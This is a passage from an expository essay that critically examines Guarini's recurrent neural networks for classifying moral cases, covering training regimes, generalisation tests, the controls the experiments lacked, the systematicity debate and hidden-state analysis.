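Subcase training presents short cases inside long ones. A trainer could also separate them in time, starting with cases that have one motive or consequence and then moving on to cases with several. By Guarini's later account, he argued in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* that understanding how the network's internal representations develop requires attending both to how the cases vary in complexity and to the generalities that build up in those representations without taking the form of sentences. He takes this to support a position between particularism and generalism, in which neither cases nor principles come first, but it doesn't follow that training should start with simple cases.

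The best-known argument for training a network on simple cases first comes from research on language. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, Elman (1993) trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, some with embedded clauses. The network failed when it got the full range of sentences from the beginning. It succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones, or when he used the full range but limited the network's memory at first and extended it in stages. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language, because it restricts them at first to short stretches that they can master.

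Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) got the opposite result in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*. Their recurrent networks learned similar artificial languages without simplified input or limited memory. When they made the languages more like English, by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. Elman's result is therefore not a reliable basis for a general rule about recurrent networks, let alone one about moral education.

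Starting with simple moral cases may cause problems later in training. In a case with one motive and no consequences, the action and the motive determine the verdict, so a network can do well by reacting strongly to whatever phrase comes last. This leads to errors when mixed cases are introduced. By then the network's outputs are close to 1 and −1, where the factor $1 - y^2$ makes corrections smallest. On the other hand, a network trained on self-defence only in combination with other motives and consequences may have difficulty learning what self-defence contributes.

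Subcase training avoids much of this dilemma. The six-phrase case contains a case with one motive and a case with two, each with its own verdict, and the network is trained on them all from the first pass. This could partly explain why subcase training succeeds, apart from memory. To test this, one would have to train networks by subcases on the same set twice, once with the short cases first and once with all the cases mixed together.

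## Test results on new and compound cases

After training, the experimenter fixes the weights and runs the network on cases outside the training set. The results on these test cases matter much more than those on the training cases, because a network with 792 adjustable weights can fit 59 verdicts in many ways, some of which amount to memorising them.

These results matter especially to particularists. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build moral judgement into machines, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) describe a dilemma for anyone building a particularist machine. The builder must either train it on every possible case, which is impossible, or get it to extrapolate to new cases without using generalisations, which they consider very hard. They count Guarini's work among the attempts to get closer to particularism with neural networks.

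### The networks of 2005 and 2006

Guarini's first paper on these networks was *Particularism and Generalism: How AI can Help us to Better Understand Moral Cognition*. AAAI (2005), a scientific society for artificial intelligence, lists it in the contents of a symposium on machine ethics. In the paper, Guarini concluded that particularism may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of moral principle.

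In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) explored Dancy's suggestion that a network might learn to classify cases without moral principles. He concluded from his simulations that "nontrivial case classification might be possible", but that reclassification (changing an earlier verdict) was "more problematic".

The abstracts of these two papers don't give accuracy figures, the number of test cases or a list of errors. They also don't distinguish between cases with one component and compound or mixed cases, so they don't show how well the earliest networks handled conflicting considerations.

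Wallach mentions 22 training cases in his description of an early version, and Guarini recalls that early versions had 14 possible phrases. If those 14 included the two names and the two actions, the other ten were motives and consequences, which allows 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 cases. The 22 training cases would be about half of one per cent of these.

"Nontrivial" presumably means that the network did more than reproduce its training examples, but how much more depends on the test cases. Suppose the training set contains a case in which Jill kills Jack out of revenge. To classify a case in which Jack kills Jill out of revenge, the network only has to treat the names as irrelevant. To classify a case in which Jill kills Jack out of revenge and many innocent lives are saved, it has to combine a motive and a consequence that count in opposite directions. A single score for both kinds of case can be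 misleading, because a network that classified all 50 easy cases correctly and all 10 mixed cases incorrectly would still score 83%.

### The networks of 2010 and 2011

In his next two publications, Guarini kept the recurrent design and compared subcase training with straight training. He reports that networks learned their training cases better with subcase training, but a network can fit its training set quickly and still generalise badly to new cases. Testing whether subcase training also improves generalisation would require comparing the test scores of two networks that had both fitted the same training set, one by each method. Guarini's later summary of this work gives no such scores.

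Subcase training also makes it harder to say which test cases are new. If all 59 training cases of the 2013 network had three components, they would contain up to 118 shorter cases with one or two components, besides the bare openings, and the network would have received a verdict on each. Any of these shorter cases that also appeared in the test set would be new to the network only as complete cases. The problem with "Jill kills Jack" could therefore also affect a large part of the test set, unless Guarini excluded such cases.

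In 2006, Guarini used his networks to explore whether Dancy might be right, but by 2010, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he was using them to raise doubts about whether networks support Dancy's view at all.

In 2013, Guarini set out an argument that generalisation creates a difficulty for some particularists. If killing and saving lives had no general tendency to count for or against an action, and did so only in particular combinations, a learner would be a "massive lookup table" with nothing to apply to a new combination. So if a network reliably classifies new combinations, something about the individual features must carry over from one case to another.

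The argument works against what Guarini calls extreme holism, but Dancy holds a moderate version. He accepts that a feature can have a default direction and adds that other features can cancel or reverse it. A network that learned default directions, along with some of the circumstances that reverse them, could generalise well. An experimenter would need test cases that contain reversals to tell whether a network had learned them.

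### The 2013 network

The largest of these experiments had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Guarini gives separate results for two groups of cases, both of which involve freedom from an imposed burden.

| Group | Training cases | Test cases | Network's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, with freedom from an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | All impermissible |
| Allowing to die, with freedom from an imposed burden | 4 | 33 | All permissible |
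| All other cases | 51 | 201 | No breakdown |

The verdicts in the first two rows follow the pattern that Guarini trained the network on. Four examples of each kind were enough for the network to extend the distinction to 66 further cases, about a quarter of the test set. A program that always gave the same verdict would match the pattern in only half of those 66 cases, so the network must have learned something about the difference between killing and allowing to die.

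Guarini's network may have needed to learn little beyond the action to classify these cases. Within the two groups, the action alone predicts every verdict, so a program that ignored all motives and consequences would get the same 66 results. Such a program would fail on other cases, for which Guarini gives no group results. For example, it would classify Jack letting Jill die out of revenge as permissible, and killing in self-defence that saves many innocent lives as impermissible.

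The 33 out of 33 result also does not rule out errors on other cases. If the 33 killings were a random sample of all such cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Guarini designed his cases rather than drawing them at random, so this calculation could overstate or understate the possible error rate.

Neither group is specifically a test of mixed cases. In "Jill kills Jack, freedom from imposed burden results", the conflict is between the action and its one consequence, not between two components. Some of the 66 cases may contain further components that conflict with one another, but Guarini doesn't give their full descriptions. He also doesn't say how many of the other 201 cases were mixed, how many of those mixed cases the network got right, or what its overall accuracy was on the 267 cases. He mentions no misclassified test cases but doesn't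 claim there were none.

Some test cases had no motive or consequence, whereas every complete training case had at least one. Only four such cases are possible with two names and two actions, so they make up at most 1.5% of the test set. The network classified two of them, "Jack kills Jill" and "Jill kills Jack", as impermissible, probably because of its subcase training. Guarini doesn't report how it classified the other two, in which Jack or Jill allows the other to die. Those results would have been more interesting, because the right classification is much less obvious.

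Guarini discusses one compound case in detail, the killing that stands for ending a difficult pregnancy. All three of its components count in Jill's favour, so a network that simply counted the considerations on each side would permit the killing by three to one. Guarini writes that he trained his network to classify it as impermissible, which it did. This shows that the network can represent a verdict that goes against the count, but it is not evidence of generalisation.

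### How much of the vocabulary did the cases cover?

The training set contains about 0.09% of the 65,536 cases that the vocabulary allows, and the test set about 0.4%. These percentages make it seem that the network learned a lot from very few cases.

The comparison flatters the network, because most of those 65,536 cases are monsters. On average they have seven components. Somebody kills in self-defence, out of revenge and to make money, and as a result many innocents suffer, many others are saved and extreme suffering comes to an end. Few people would know what to say about such a case, and Guarini's own examples are much shorter. The longest ones he discusses have three components. There are 1,880 cases with three or fewer:

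$$4\left[\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}+\binom{14}{3}\right] = 4\,(1+14+91+364) = 1{,}880$$

If all of Guarini's cases are in this range, the training set covers about 3% of it, and the training and test sets together cover 17%. A network that learns to ignore names has only 940 different cases to classify.

Many of the short cases are mixed, with some components counting in favour of the action and others against it. Guarini's descriptions make it fairly clear that eight of the fourteen components count in favour, including self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering and the saving of many innocent lives. Three count against, namely revenge, making money and the suffering of many innocents. The direction of the other three is uncertain. Depending on which way they count, between 49% and 71% of the cases with up to three components are mixed, and between 87% and 98% are mixed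 across the whole vocabulary. A network that could handle only unmixed cases would therefore fail to cover many of the cases that even this small vocabulary allows.

The test cases also use the same phrases and the same person's verdicts as the training cases, so success on them shows that the network can recombine familiar parts. This is the kind of generalisation that matters when someone hears a new fact about a broken promise. But it is narrower than what people usually mean by applying moral knowledge to new situations, which often contain something that none of the earlier ones did.

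### Would simple addition have done as well?

The most important missing control is a comparison with a much simpler program. Suppose that this program gives every phrase one fixed number, like the two-input network for killing and self-defence, adds up the numbers and permits the action if the total is above zero. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Phrase | Number |
|---|---|
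| kills | −4 |
| allows to die | 0 |
| in self-defence | +5 |
| to defend the innocent | +2 |
| many innocent lives are saved | +2 |
| freedom from an imposed burden (as motive or result) | +1 |
| freedom from nine months in bed | +1 |
| freedom from invasion of privacy | +1 |
| to make money | −2 |
| out of revenge | −2 |

The names score 0. A bare killing scores −4, and killing to make money scores −6. Killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent, with many lives saved, scores +5. Allowing someone to die out of revenge scores −2. Killing that results in freedom from a burden scores −3, but allowing someone to die with the same result scores +1. Jill's killing of Jack in the pregnancy case scores −4 + 3 = −1. Even Guarini's test with a blank in place of the action comes out the same way, at +1, if the blank also scores 0.

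Ten numbers chosen by hand reproduce every individual verdict in that list. These verdicts therefore require nothing more elaborate than addition, though this doesn't show that Guarini's network works by addition. The program might still fail on the rest of the test set, for example on the 33 killings that bring freedom from a burden. Guarini's network classified all 33 as impermissible, but if one of them is also in self-defence, the program scores it at −4 + 5 + 1 = +2 and permits it.

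Changing the numbers would not help. If killing in self-defence is permissible, its total is above zero, and adding a consideration in its favour can only raise the total. A single test case of this kind would therefore prove that the network does more than add up considerations, but if the group contains no such case, the results give no reason to think it does.

An experimenter could run this control properly by letting the simple program learn its numbers from the same 59 cases. It would need only 16 numbers, one for each action, motive and consequence, and standard methods find suitable numbers whenever they exist. If the program matched the network on the 267 test cases, a generalist would have a good reply to Dancy, because the cases would follow a short pattern that a person could read and use as a list of 16 numbers. If the program did clearly worse, the difference would measure how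 much the network had learned about how features interact.

In a note to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini mentions a machine learning program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that arrived at a short, surveyable principle for part of biomedical ethics, and he points out how limited that domain was. His own domain is also limited, with two actions and fourteen motives and consequences, so the comparison is worthwhile.

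### Other controls

Guarini's 2013 papers give no results for repeated runs from different starting weights. The 59 verdicts only loosely constrain most of the 792 weights, so two networks could agree on every training case and disagree on dozens of test cases. Guarini says he could not get smaller networks to train reliably, which suggests that he ran many of them and that the outcomes varied. If he had trained twenty networks of the final size, the spread in their test scores would have shown how much the scores depended on the starting weights, and their disagreements would have shown which cases the training set leaves unsettled.

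Guarini's results also don't show how similar the test cases were to the training cases. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, an evaluation of programs that judge a moral dilemma by comparing it with earlier ones, reports accuracy by the number of training cases that matched the test case. With even one match, all the methods were likely to find the correct answer. A useful equivalent for Guarini's network would separate test cases that differ from a training case only in the names, or in the order of two motives, from those that combine components for the first time.

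A stricter test would use only mixed cases. The vocabulary contains between 33 and 48 pairs of components that count in opposite directions, depending on the three uncertain components. With four openings for each pair, there are between 132 and 192 such cases. An experimenter could train the network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest, as long as every component appeared somewhere in the training set. The score on the held-out pairs would be the most direct measure of whether the network can weigh considerations it has never received together.

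The test with the blank needs its own controls. Guarini takes the network's output of "permissible" as evidence that freedom from a burden counts in favour of an act. But the pattern he used as the blank may resemble "allows to die" more than "kills", in which case the network may have treated the blank as allowing to die. Running the blank with no motive or consequence would help rule this out. If the output was already "permissible", the freedom from a burden may have contributed nothing. Repeating the test with several blanks, and with revenge in place of freedom from a burden, would also help.

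In *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, Guarini and Benko (2016) later compared two networks that classify moral situations and found that one had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise. They were studying the effects of the order in which information arrives, but researchers could use the same approach to compare a recurrent network with the program that only adds.

Only the modeller appears to have judged the test cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify evaluations of ethical machines partly by whether the standard comes from experts, from non-experts or from the law. For Guarini's network, the standard came from one expert, Guarini himself, who also chose the training cases. A second person could read the 59 training cases with their verdicts and then predict the verdicts on the 267 test cases. If that person disagreed with Guarini on 20 of them, a network that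 also disagreed with him on 20 would be doing about as well as anyone could expect.

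## Why cases with considerations on both sides are hard

A network can get a mixed case wrong because its training cases don't contain enough information to settle the verdict, so even a perfect learner would have to guess. A trainer can supply the missing information by adding cases. If the information is already there, the network can still fail because its design prevents it from learning that information or retaining it until the end of the case, and the trainer then needs a different network.

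In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini trained a network on cases that had a motive or a consequence, but never both. The network correctly classified some new cases that had both, but failed on those that combined a bad motive with a good consequence. For example, it classified "Jill kills Jack out of revenge; lives of many innocents are saved" as permissible, when the intended verdict was impermissible. After Guarini added six training cases with both a motive and a consequence, the network classified this case correctly. This suggests that the original training cases lacked necessary information, but a fault in the network's design could have produced the same error.

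### Directions without strengths

A program that only adds can illustrate how information can be missing. The numbers below are invented, and a case is permissible if its total is above zero.

| Phrase | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| kills | −2 | −2 |
| allows to die | −1 | −1 |
| in self-defence | +3 | +3 |
| freedom from an imposed burden | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| many innocents suffer | −0.5 | −4 |

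Two actions and three components make six single-component cases. Killing in self-defence scores +1 in both versions, and killing that brings freedom from a burden scores −0.5. Killing that leaves many innocents suffering scores −2.5 in version A and −6 in version B, so it is impermissible in both. The versions also agree on the three cases of allowing someone to die. But "Jill kills Jack in self-defence; many innocents suffer" scores −2 + 3 − 0.5 = +0.5 in version A, which makes it permissible, and −2 + 3 − 4 = −3 in version B, which makes it impermissible. A network could judge all six simple cases correctly with either set of numbers, and the trainer couldn't tell from those judgements which set it had learned.

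The network can learn from simple cases that self-defence counts in favour of an action, since it has to be worth more than 2 to make a killing permissible, but not exactly how much it counts. For the suffering of innocents, it can't learn even the direction. Killing and allowing to die are both impermissible on their own in this example, so adding a bad consequence doesn't change either verdict. The suffering could count slightly in favour, at +0.5, and all six verdicts would still be right. To learn the direction from a simple case, the network would need an action that is permissible unless innocent people suffer from it, such as opening a floodgate.

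The most direct way to decide between the two versions is to add the mixed case itself to the training set. If its verdict is "impermissible", the suffering must count at least 1 against the action, which rules out version A. If its verdict is "permissible", the suffering must count less than 1, which rules out version B. Neither verdict fixes the exact number, since −1.5 would do as well as −4. Each mixed case is like one weighing on a balance, and different cases put different amounts in the other pan:

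| Case to which the suffering is added | Total before the suffering |
|---|---|
| Allowing to die, with freedom from a burden | +0.5 |
| Killing in self-defence | +1 |
| Allowing to die in self-defence | +2 |
| Killing in self-defence, with freedom from a burden | +2.5 |
| Allowing to die in self-defence, with freedom from a burden | +3.5 |

Any of the last four cases would separate version A from version B, but the top one would not, because a weight of −0.5 already brings its total down to zero. A trainer with room for only a few mixed cases should therefore choose them carefully. Guarini's case of the difficult pregnancy is useful because, in a program that only adds weights, the verdict "impermissible" means that killing must outweigh three favourable considerations combined.

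### Why the guess leans towards permissible

When the training cases don't determine how strongly a consideration counts, training still settles on one value, and some values are more likely than others. Suppose an adding network has learned that killing alone scores −2, which gives an output of tanh(−2) = −0.964. It has not yet learned anything about revenge or saving innocent lives.

The target for killing out of revenge is −1, so the error is 0.036. The target for a killing that saves many innocent lives is 1, so the error is 1.964. The correction to a phrase's weight is proportional to the error, and the other factors are the same in both cases, so the first correction for saving lives is about 55 times as large as the one for revenge.

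Training gives the good consequence a large weight because it has to overturn the verdict on killing. The bad motive keeps a small weight because the killing already accounts for the verdict. When the two occur together, the good consequence outweighs the bad motive, which is the error Guarini's network made in 2006. His network had hidden units and did more than add weights, so the calculation is a plausible explanation of the error but doesn't prove it. It also explains how as few as six extra cases could help. A case in which revenge decides the verdict despite a good consequence produces a large error, so training increases the weight on revenge.

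### Features that change one another

So far, every feature has had one fixed number, but Guarini describes several ways one feature can change how much another counts. An amplifier makes a feature count more in its usual direction, and an attenuator makes it count less. An enabler is a condition that must hold before a feature counts at all, and a disabler stops a feature from counting.

Guarini's main example is preplanning. If bank robbers plan in detail how to kill the tellers, even tellers who don't resist, the planning makes the killing worse. A country defending itself against invasion may also plan how to kill enemy soldiers, but within the laws of war. This planning may make the killing count less against the action, because it keeps the violence under control. Preplanning is then an amplifier in the robbery and an attenuator in the war, though Guarini grants that people's intuitions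 about such cases vary. His example of a disabler is circumstances beyond your control that make a promise impossible to keep, so that breaking it no longer counts against you.

The formula for lying in a bluffing game can represent all of these effects. A feature that changes the score by $w$ on its own changes it by $w + u$ when a second feature is present. If $w$ is −2, a $u$ of −1 amplifies the feature's effect to −3, +1 attenuates it to −1, +2 disables it by reducing it to 0, and +5 reverses it to +3.

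Interactions make the shortage of information much worse. Each of the 91 pairs of motives and consequences could have its own $u$, and a single-component case contains none of these pairs. Even the verdict on a mixed case has more than one possible explanation. If killing in self-defence is impermissible when many innocents suffer, the suffering may count 4 against it, as in version B, or it may count only 0.5 and also disable the self-defence, for a total of −2.5. The trainer could test which explanation is right by replacing self-defence with the saving of many innocent lives, at +4 for instance. The total is then −2 if the suffering counts 4, but +1.5 if its main effect was to disable self-defence.

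Philosophers also find it hard to isolate what one feature contributes to a moral judgement. One method is to imagine the feature without any other relevant feature. Dancy objects that the conditions that enable or disable a feature are themselves relevant, and if we remove those too, there may be no answer to whether a broken promise counts for or against an action. Guarini proposes removing only the other contributing features and keeping the enablers and disablers. He acknowledges that this works only if no contributing feature also enables or disables another.

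He does allow contributing features to reduce one another's weight, as his weaker kind of contributory standard permits. For example, self-defence may count in favour of an act and also reduce how much the killing counts against it.

Single-component cases are the closest the MCC's training comes to this test of isolation, and they have the same weakness. What a network learns about a feature from such a case applies reliably to a mixed case only if the other components don't change that feature's effect. Guarini had not analysed his trained network enough to say whether any of its features amplify or attenuate others.

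### A pattern that addition cannot represent

If one feature fully reverses another, more training cases won't help a program that only adds. Driving on the left is right in Britain and wrong in France, and driving on the right is the other way round. Let $L$ be 1 if the driver keeps left, and let $B$ be 1 if the road is in Britain and 0 if it is in France. The driving is wrong when exactly one of the two is 1, a pattern that logicians call exclusive-or. An adding program with a constant $b$ and weights $w_L$ and $w_B$ would have to satisfy four conditions:

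$$b > 0, \qquad b + w_L \le 0, \qquad b + w_B \le 0, \qquad b + w_L + w_B > 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $2b + w_L + w_B \le 0$. Adding the two outer ones gives $2b + w_L + w_B > 0$. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

A single hidden unit $H$ that switches on only when both features are present solves the problem:

$$S = 1 - 2L - 2B + 4H$$

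The score is now +1 for keeping right in France or left in Britain, and −1 for keeping left in France or right in Britain.

But a network with hidden units won't necessarily find this solution. Suppose the training set leaves out drivers who keep left in Britain. The formula $1 - 2L - 2B$ fits the other three cases perfectly, but it scores the missing one at −3. The hidden unit $H$ is off in all three training cases. Since the correction to a weight is proportional to the activation of the unit it comes from, the weight from $H$ to the output never changes. Hidden units in a real network are rarely exactly off, so the weight would change a little, but not in response to any verdict about keeping left in Britain.

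The MCC has 24 hidden units, which is plenty for representing a few reversals. A network without hidden units could not represent them. But to learn a particular reversal, the MCC must still be trained on cases that show it, or on cases similar enough for the reversal to carry over.

### Memory and length

The MCC's design always puts consequences last, so if the influence of early phrases fades before the case ends, the consequences will tend to determine the network's judgement. This causes no error in a compound case where everything supports the same judgement, but it does in a mixed case whenever the motive should outweigh the consequences.

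A unit may also be good at remembering and still be hard to train. The toy network from the section on input had a hidden unit that receives 1.5 times its own previous activation. After "kills" switches it on, it settles at 0.859 and stays there for as long as nothing else pushes it. But its sensitivity to small changes in its own past is

$$\frac{\partial h(t)}{\partial h(t-1)} = 1.5\,\big(1 - h(t)^2\big) = 1.5\,(1 - 0.859^2) \approx 0.39$$

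Over five steps the factor is 0.39⁵, or about 1%. Backpropagation through time multiplies the error by this factor as it works back, so a mistake at the end of a case has almost no effect on how the unit responds to a phrase five steps earlier. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and the simpler procedure that Elman used doesn't solve it.

Later recurrent networks have gates, extra units that control how much of the old state to keep or overwrite. When a gate keeps the old state, both the stored information and the error can pass through many steps with little loss. The best-known designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU).

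Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, compared both designs with simple recurrent networks like the MCC. They built a test, SCAN, in which a network must turn a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into the right sequence of actions. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, none longer than nine words. They tried 180 configurations, each from five random starting points.

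In one experiment, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best LSTM got 99.8% of the new commands right, but the best simple recurrent network got less than 1.5% and did no better on the commands it had trained on. With attention, which gives a network access to its states after each earlier word, the simple networks averaged 59.7%.

This result is awkward for the MCC's design, since nine words is not much longer than Guarini's six-phrase cases. But the MCC has to produce only one number, while a SCAN network has to produce up to 48 actions in the right order from its memory of a command. Guarini's network also learned its training cases, while the simple networks trained on SCAN did not learn theirs. Poor memory could still handicap the MCC on longer cases, but the SCAN results don't show that it caused any particular moral error.

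Cases longer than any in the training set are a separate concern. If a network has only read cases of up to six phrases and is then given one with eight, the last two phrases act on hidden states of a kind that training never had a chance to correct. Lake and Baroni tested something similar by training networks on all commands that need up to 22 actions and testing them on those that need 24 or more. The best configuration, a GRU with attention, averaged 20.8% accuracy. This rose to 60.2% when they gave it the correct length of each answer, so stopping at the wrong point explained much but not all of the failure. Accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions, although one extra action hardly makes a command harder to understand.

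The MCC never has to determine when to stop, so that part of the difficulty doesn't apply to it. But length still confounds tests of mixed cases, because a mixed case has at least two components and is always longer than a case with one. If a network trained only on single-component cases fails on mixed ones, the experimenter should also test it on unmixed cases of the same length.

### One number for every verdict

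Another limitation of the MCC is that its single output doesn't distinguish a painful conflict from a trivial case or an incomplete one, although the hidden units may be in quite different states. If killing scores −2 and another feature scores +2, the total and the output are both zero. The output would also be zero for a case in which nothing morally relevant happens, and in straight training, zero is the target for a case that isn't finished.

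The coarse targets also make the network less likely to show that a case is close. Two outputs would help, one for the considerations in favour and one for those against. A case with considerations on both sides would then produce (2, 2), and a trivial case (0, 0). But the trainer would have to supply two numbers for each case, and people find it much easier to say whether an action is permissible than to say how strong the considerations are on each side.

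### Can networks combine what they know?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a more general attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain it with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who can understand this sentence can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and vice versa. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity.

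A system that works with symbols is systematic almost automatically. It represents the sentence as a relation with three places, $I(a, b, c)$, and whatever can fill the places in one order can fill them in another. A network doesn't have to represent Ann, Bill and the introduction as separate parts, so nothing guarantees that learning one sentence will help with the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that connectionism doesn't explain why all human minds are systematic. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically, since it could be the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

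The moral equivalent is that anyone who can judge "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" can also judge "Jack kills Jill in self-defence". The MCC's design doesn't guarantee this. Wallach reports that an early version could become biased when the cases about Jack and Jill didn't match, which is an example of the kind of failure that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that networks need special arrangements to achieve systematicity, and proposed one. His networks multiply the vector for each item by a vector for its role, so that "Jill as killer" and "Jill as victim" have different patterns with a known relation between them. The MCC has no such mechanism and must infer roles from the order of phrases.

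Lake and Baroni tested the charge with SCAN. They trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command for the other verbs, such as "walk twice", and then tested them on commands like "jump twice". A person who learned a new verb could do this at once. The networks did very badly, although they had done very well when the commands were divided at random between training and testing. When trained on a random 4% of all commands, the best overall network got about 93% of the rest right. With 2% it got 54%, and with 1% about 5%. The networks could recombine parts that had appeared in many combinations, but they had great trouble with a part that had only appeared alone.

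Several replies followed quickly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN isn't necessarily a test of strong generalisation, and cites earlier work in which a small number of recurrent networks, identical except for their starting weights, did learn to combine functions. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) tested networks on new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words that had already appeared in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably more, but still not systematically.

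*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure partly to the training set. "Jump" never appeared in a combination there, and the networks had memorised this real bias in the data. A new architecture that processed syntax and meaning separately did substantially better on the same data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at each position in a sequence, also did better than recurrent ones. The convolutional networks' errors were still unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

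In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a more ambitious reply in *Nature*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on a long series of small artificial languages. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three for operations such as repeating or reversing them. Each training item gave the network example phrases with their meanings, then a new phrase to interpret. The network therefore practised working out a language from a few examples, including how to use a word that had only appeared alone. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method matched human systematicity.

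Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, because they found that the trained model struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic on many problems within it. For example, the training languages never produced more than eight discs, so they included the rule "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment needed no special training to do the task. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even good performance would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument without an explanation of why the method guarantees it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also concludes that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity.

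The demand for a guarantee matters more to a theory of the human mind than to someone who wants to know whether a network will give the intended verdict on a new case, because a network could do that reliably for reasons nobody has explained. The SCAN scores also come from small recurrent networks from 2017, so they are weak evidence of the limits of much larger ones.

More importantly, SCAN is a limited guide to mixed moral cases. Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean also knows what "jump twice" means, but knowing that self-defence counts in favour of an action and that the suffering of innocents counts against it isn't enough to reach a verdict when both are present. Even a perfectly systematic learner would therefore be unable to choose between version A and version B.

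### Telling the causes apart

The moral results suggest, though not decisively, that missing information is the main cause. Guarini's 2006 network was not trained on any cases that combined a motive with a consequence, and it failed on exactly the combinations where the relative strength of the two mattered. Training on six more cases corrected the error he describes, so the network's design must have allowed it to keep a motive in memory until it received the consequence.

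The weakness in this argument is that the extra cases were also longer. They may have trained the network to retain information about motives, which was of little use when every case ended with its only motive or consequence. A network that had lost the information about revenge and responded mostly to the last phrase would also have classified the killing that saved many lives as permissible.

The opposite kind of mixed case would separate the two explanations. The experimenter could go back to a network trained only on single-component cases and give it a killing with a good motive and a bad consequence:

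| Test case | If bad features are too weak | If early phrases fade |
|---|---|---|
| Kills out of revenge; many innocent lives are saved | Permissible | Permissible |
| Kills in self-defence; many innocents suffer | Permissible | Impermissible |

A larger experiment could use verdicts calculated from a formula, so that every mixed case has a known answer. The experimenter would train simple recurrent networks on the six single-component cases from the illustration, then score their answers to the mixed cases against both version A and version B. Both versions give those six cases the same verdicts, so no network could do well by both standards, however good its memory. The experimenter would then add some mixed cases with version B's verdicts to the training set and test the networks on the rest.

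Feedforward networks, which have nothing to remember, would train on the same cases for comparison. If both kinds of network scored equally high after the mixed cases were added, the original problem was missing information. If the recurrent networks still scored lower, and the gap grew with the number of phrases after the decisive one, the problem would be their memory. To test for a lack of systematicity, the experimenter could leave every mixed case in which Jack is the killer out of training, then test the networks on those cases by swapping the names. The correct verdicts follow from what the networks have already learned about Jill, so missing information about relative strengths would not explain errors.

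## What the network's internal representations show

A controlled test with new cases can show only indirectly whether a network weighs considerations separately, so Guarini also examined the hidden units. After the MCC processes the last phrase of a case, each of its 24 hidden units holds a number, and these numbers are the output unit's only input. Used as coordinates, they place the case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, called the network's state space. Guarini plotted all 326 of his training and test cases in this space.

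Churchland treats such a space as a map of similarity, in which cases that the network represents as similar lie close together. Guarini trained the MCC only on verdicts about cases, without any information about which cases resembled one another, and the arrangement of the points was a by-product of learning those verdicts. He compares this with children, who recognise similarities despite getting very little instruction in them.

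### The main directions in the space

Nobody can look at a plot with 24 axes. Principal component analysis makes the problem smaller by finding the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the greatest remaining spread, and so on. If $h$ is the list of hidden activations for a case, $\bar h$ is the average over all cases, and $u_k$ is a vector of length 1 along direction $k$, then the position of the case on component $k$ is

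$$z_k = u_k \cdot (h - \bar h)$$

The 24 components together contain the same information as the 24 hidden units. The analysis only rotates the axes so that the first few components account for as much of the variation as possible.

Guarini displayed 14 components at once by drawing each case as a cone. The position of the base shows three components, the width of the base and the height of the cone show one each, and where the tip points shows three more. The colours of the base and the shell, each a mixture of red, green and blue, show the other six.

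On the first principal component, the impermissible cases lay to the right of zero and the permissible ones to the left. Principal component analysis doesn't use the verdicts, so this separation comes from the network. It isn't surprising, because the output unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so training has to separate the two kinds of case along some direction before the outputs can get close to 1 and −1. A wide gap between the two groups produces a large spread, and the first component is the direction of greatest spread.

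The order of the cases along this component is more informative. Cases generally lay further to the right the more they involved killing, revenge, the suffering of many innocents and similar features, and further to the left the more they involved self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden, the relief of extreme suffering and the like.

The height of the cones represents the fifth component. Among the permissible cases, those with freedom from an imposed burden had tall cones, as did those in which many innocent lives were saved, and cases with both had even taller ones. Self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering also went with tall cones, and cases with both of these had cones as tall as cases with the first pair. The fifth component therefore tracks other features as well as freedom from a burden. A principal component is a direction of large variation, and the method does not require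 it to correspond to a single phrase.

The same plot for an untrained network would be a useful comparison. Even with random weights, two cases that share most of their phrases tend to produce similar hidden activations, because the same vectors pass through the same connections. Some clustering by feature is therefore an effect of the encoding. But nothing in an untrained network would make killing and revenge move cases in the same direction. The vectors for those phrases carry no information about their meaning, so that part of the pattern must come from the verdicts.

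### How far is a case from a group of cases?

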